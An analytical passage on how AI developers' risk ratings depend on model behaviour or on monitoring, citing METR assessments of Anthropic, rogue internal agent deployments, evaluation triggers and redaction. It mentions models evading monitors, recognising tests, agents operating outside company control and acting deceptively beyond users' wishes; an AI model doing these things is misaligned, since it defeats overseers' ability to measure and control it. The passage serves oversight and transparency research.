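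Company A has no monitoring, but its model succeeds only once in 100 attempts. Company B's model would always succeed, but monitoring stops 99% of the attempts. Both companies can truthfully publish the same low figure. Company A's figure lapses as its models improve, while company B's lapses when somebody changes the monitoring. (The middle row assumes that a more capable model is no better at evading company B's monitors, which is optimistic.)

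A risk rating that depends on a model's good behavior can become invalid even if the company keeps every safeguard in place. New training may change how the model behaves, or the model may learn to recognise the tests. Such a rating should not automatically carry over to the next model.

If METR is right about the August rating, Anthropic is closer to company A than its own argument implies, and keeping its monitoring unchanged would not be enough to keep the risk low. One of Anthropic's tests gives a sense of how much further automated research could advance. In it, models try to find the root causes of past technical problems at the company, excluding tasks that Mythos Preview already does reliably. Mythos 5 solved 50.3% and Model 2 solved 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

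The two scores suggest that the rating could stop being valid through ordinary progress, without any failure at the company. They don't show when a model will reach 85%, particularly as Mythos 5 scored slightly below the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8%.

### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic has several triggers for assessing risk. In February it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it now reviews a powerful new model before using it widely inside the company. Model 2 first went to a few places with better controls. But reviewers have little time at that stage, and most of their evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

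Updating a risk rating on a fixed schedule works well when the risk grows slowly. If a rating depends on safeguards, as company B's does, the developer should update it whenever those safeguards change or fail. Otherwise, the filters could stop working the day after a report and leave readers relying on the old rating for months.

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if automation makes AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. The company regards this as an early warning of the far greater acceleration it fears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

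METR reached this view after seeing a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. It still could not say definitely whether the models had crossed the threshold, so ordinary readers cannot check. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since its February report. Mowshowitz found the new wording acceptable, if harder to parse, but expects companies to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. A trigger is more useful if it depends on something people can observe without much argument, such as whether a filter has been off for more than a day.

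### What outsiders could see

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The main concern was a *rogue deployment*, in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or control. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, so it described how the companies were working during those four weeks, not just the state of one model at its release.

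METR (2026) summarizes the varied evidence it used. It set agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It used a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and agents can now recreate programs that would take people weeks to recreate. It also compared real incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how deceptive it was, and considered which expected evidence was missing.

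METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers could follow most of the reasoning themselves. This is much harder with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers can therefore see that important evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which METR itself considers very uncertain.

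Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so checking them is not yet the main task. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Her criticism seems right for a rating such as "low", which is consistent with almost any result, but a claim that a named safeguard ran on all traffic between two dates is easier to verify.

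### The case for saying less

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. In the pilot, Anthropic removed text that would help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text whose benefit to the public would not outweigh the harm of publishing it. It showed METR and an internal review team all the redacted text and asked both to comment on the redactions. For the October assessment, it said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If faster AI progress is dangerous, that is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

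Testing without safeguards also has drawbacks. The four incidents at Anthropic happened in tests that ran, as is standard, without the cyber safeguards it uses on released models. A misconfiguration connected the models being tested to the internet. A developer that tested every new model with each safeguard removed in turn would have more chances to make such mistakes. It would also need staff and computing power that it could otherwise use to improve the safeguards.

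More numbers would not necessarily make the claims more reliable, because experts would have to guess many of the figures in an uplift model. A company that discloses its mistakes can look worse than one that does not. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the August report, also credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Readers who treat every disclosed failure as proof of unusual carelessness will encourage other companies to disclose less.

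These reasons justify keeping some evidence private, but not withholding what a rating depends on. A company can state that a low rating depends on its filters, report when they were running, and say how soon it will reassess the risk if they stop, all without describing how the filters work.
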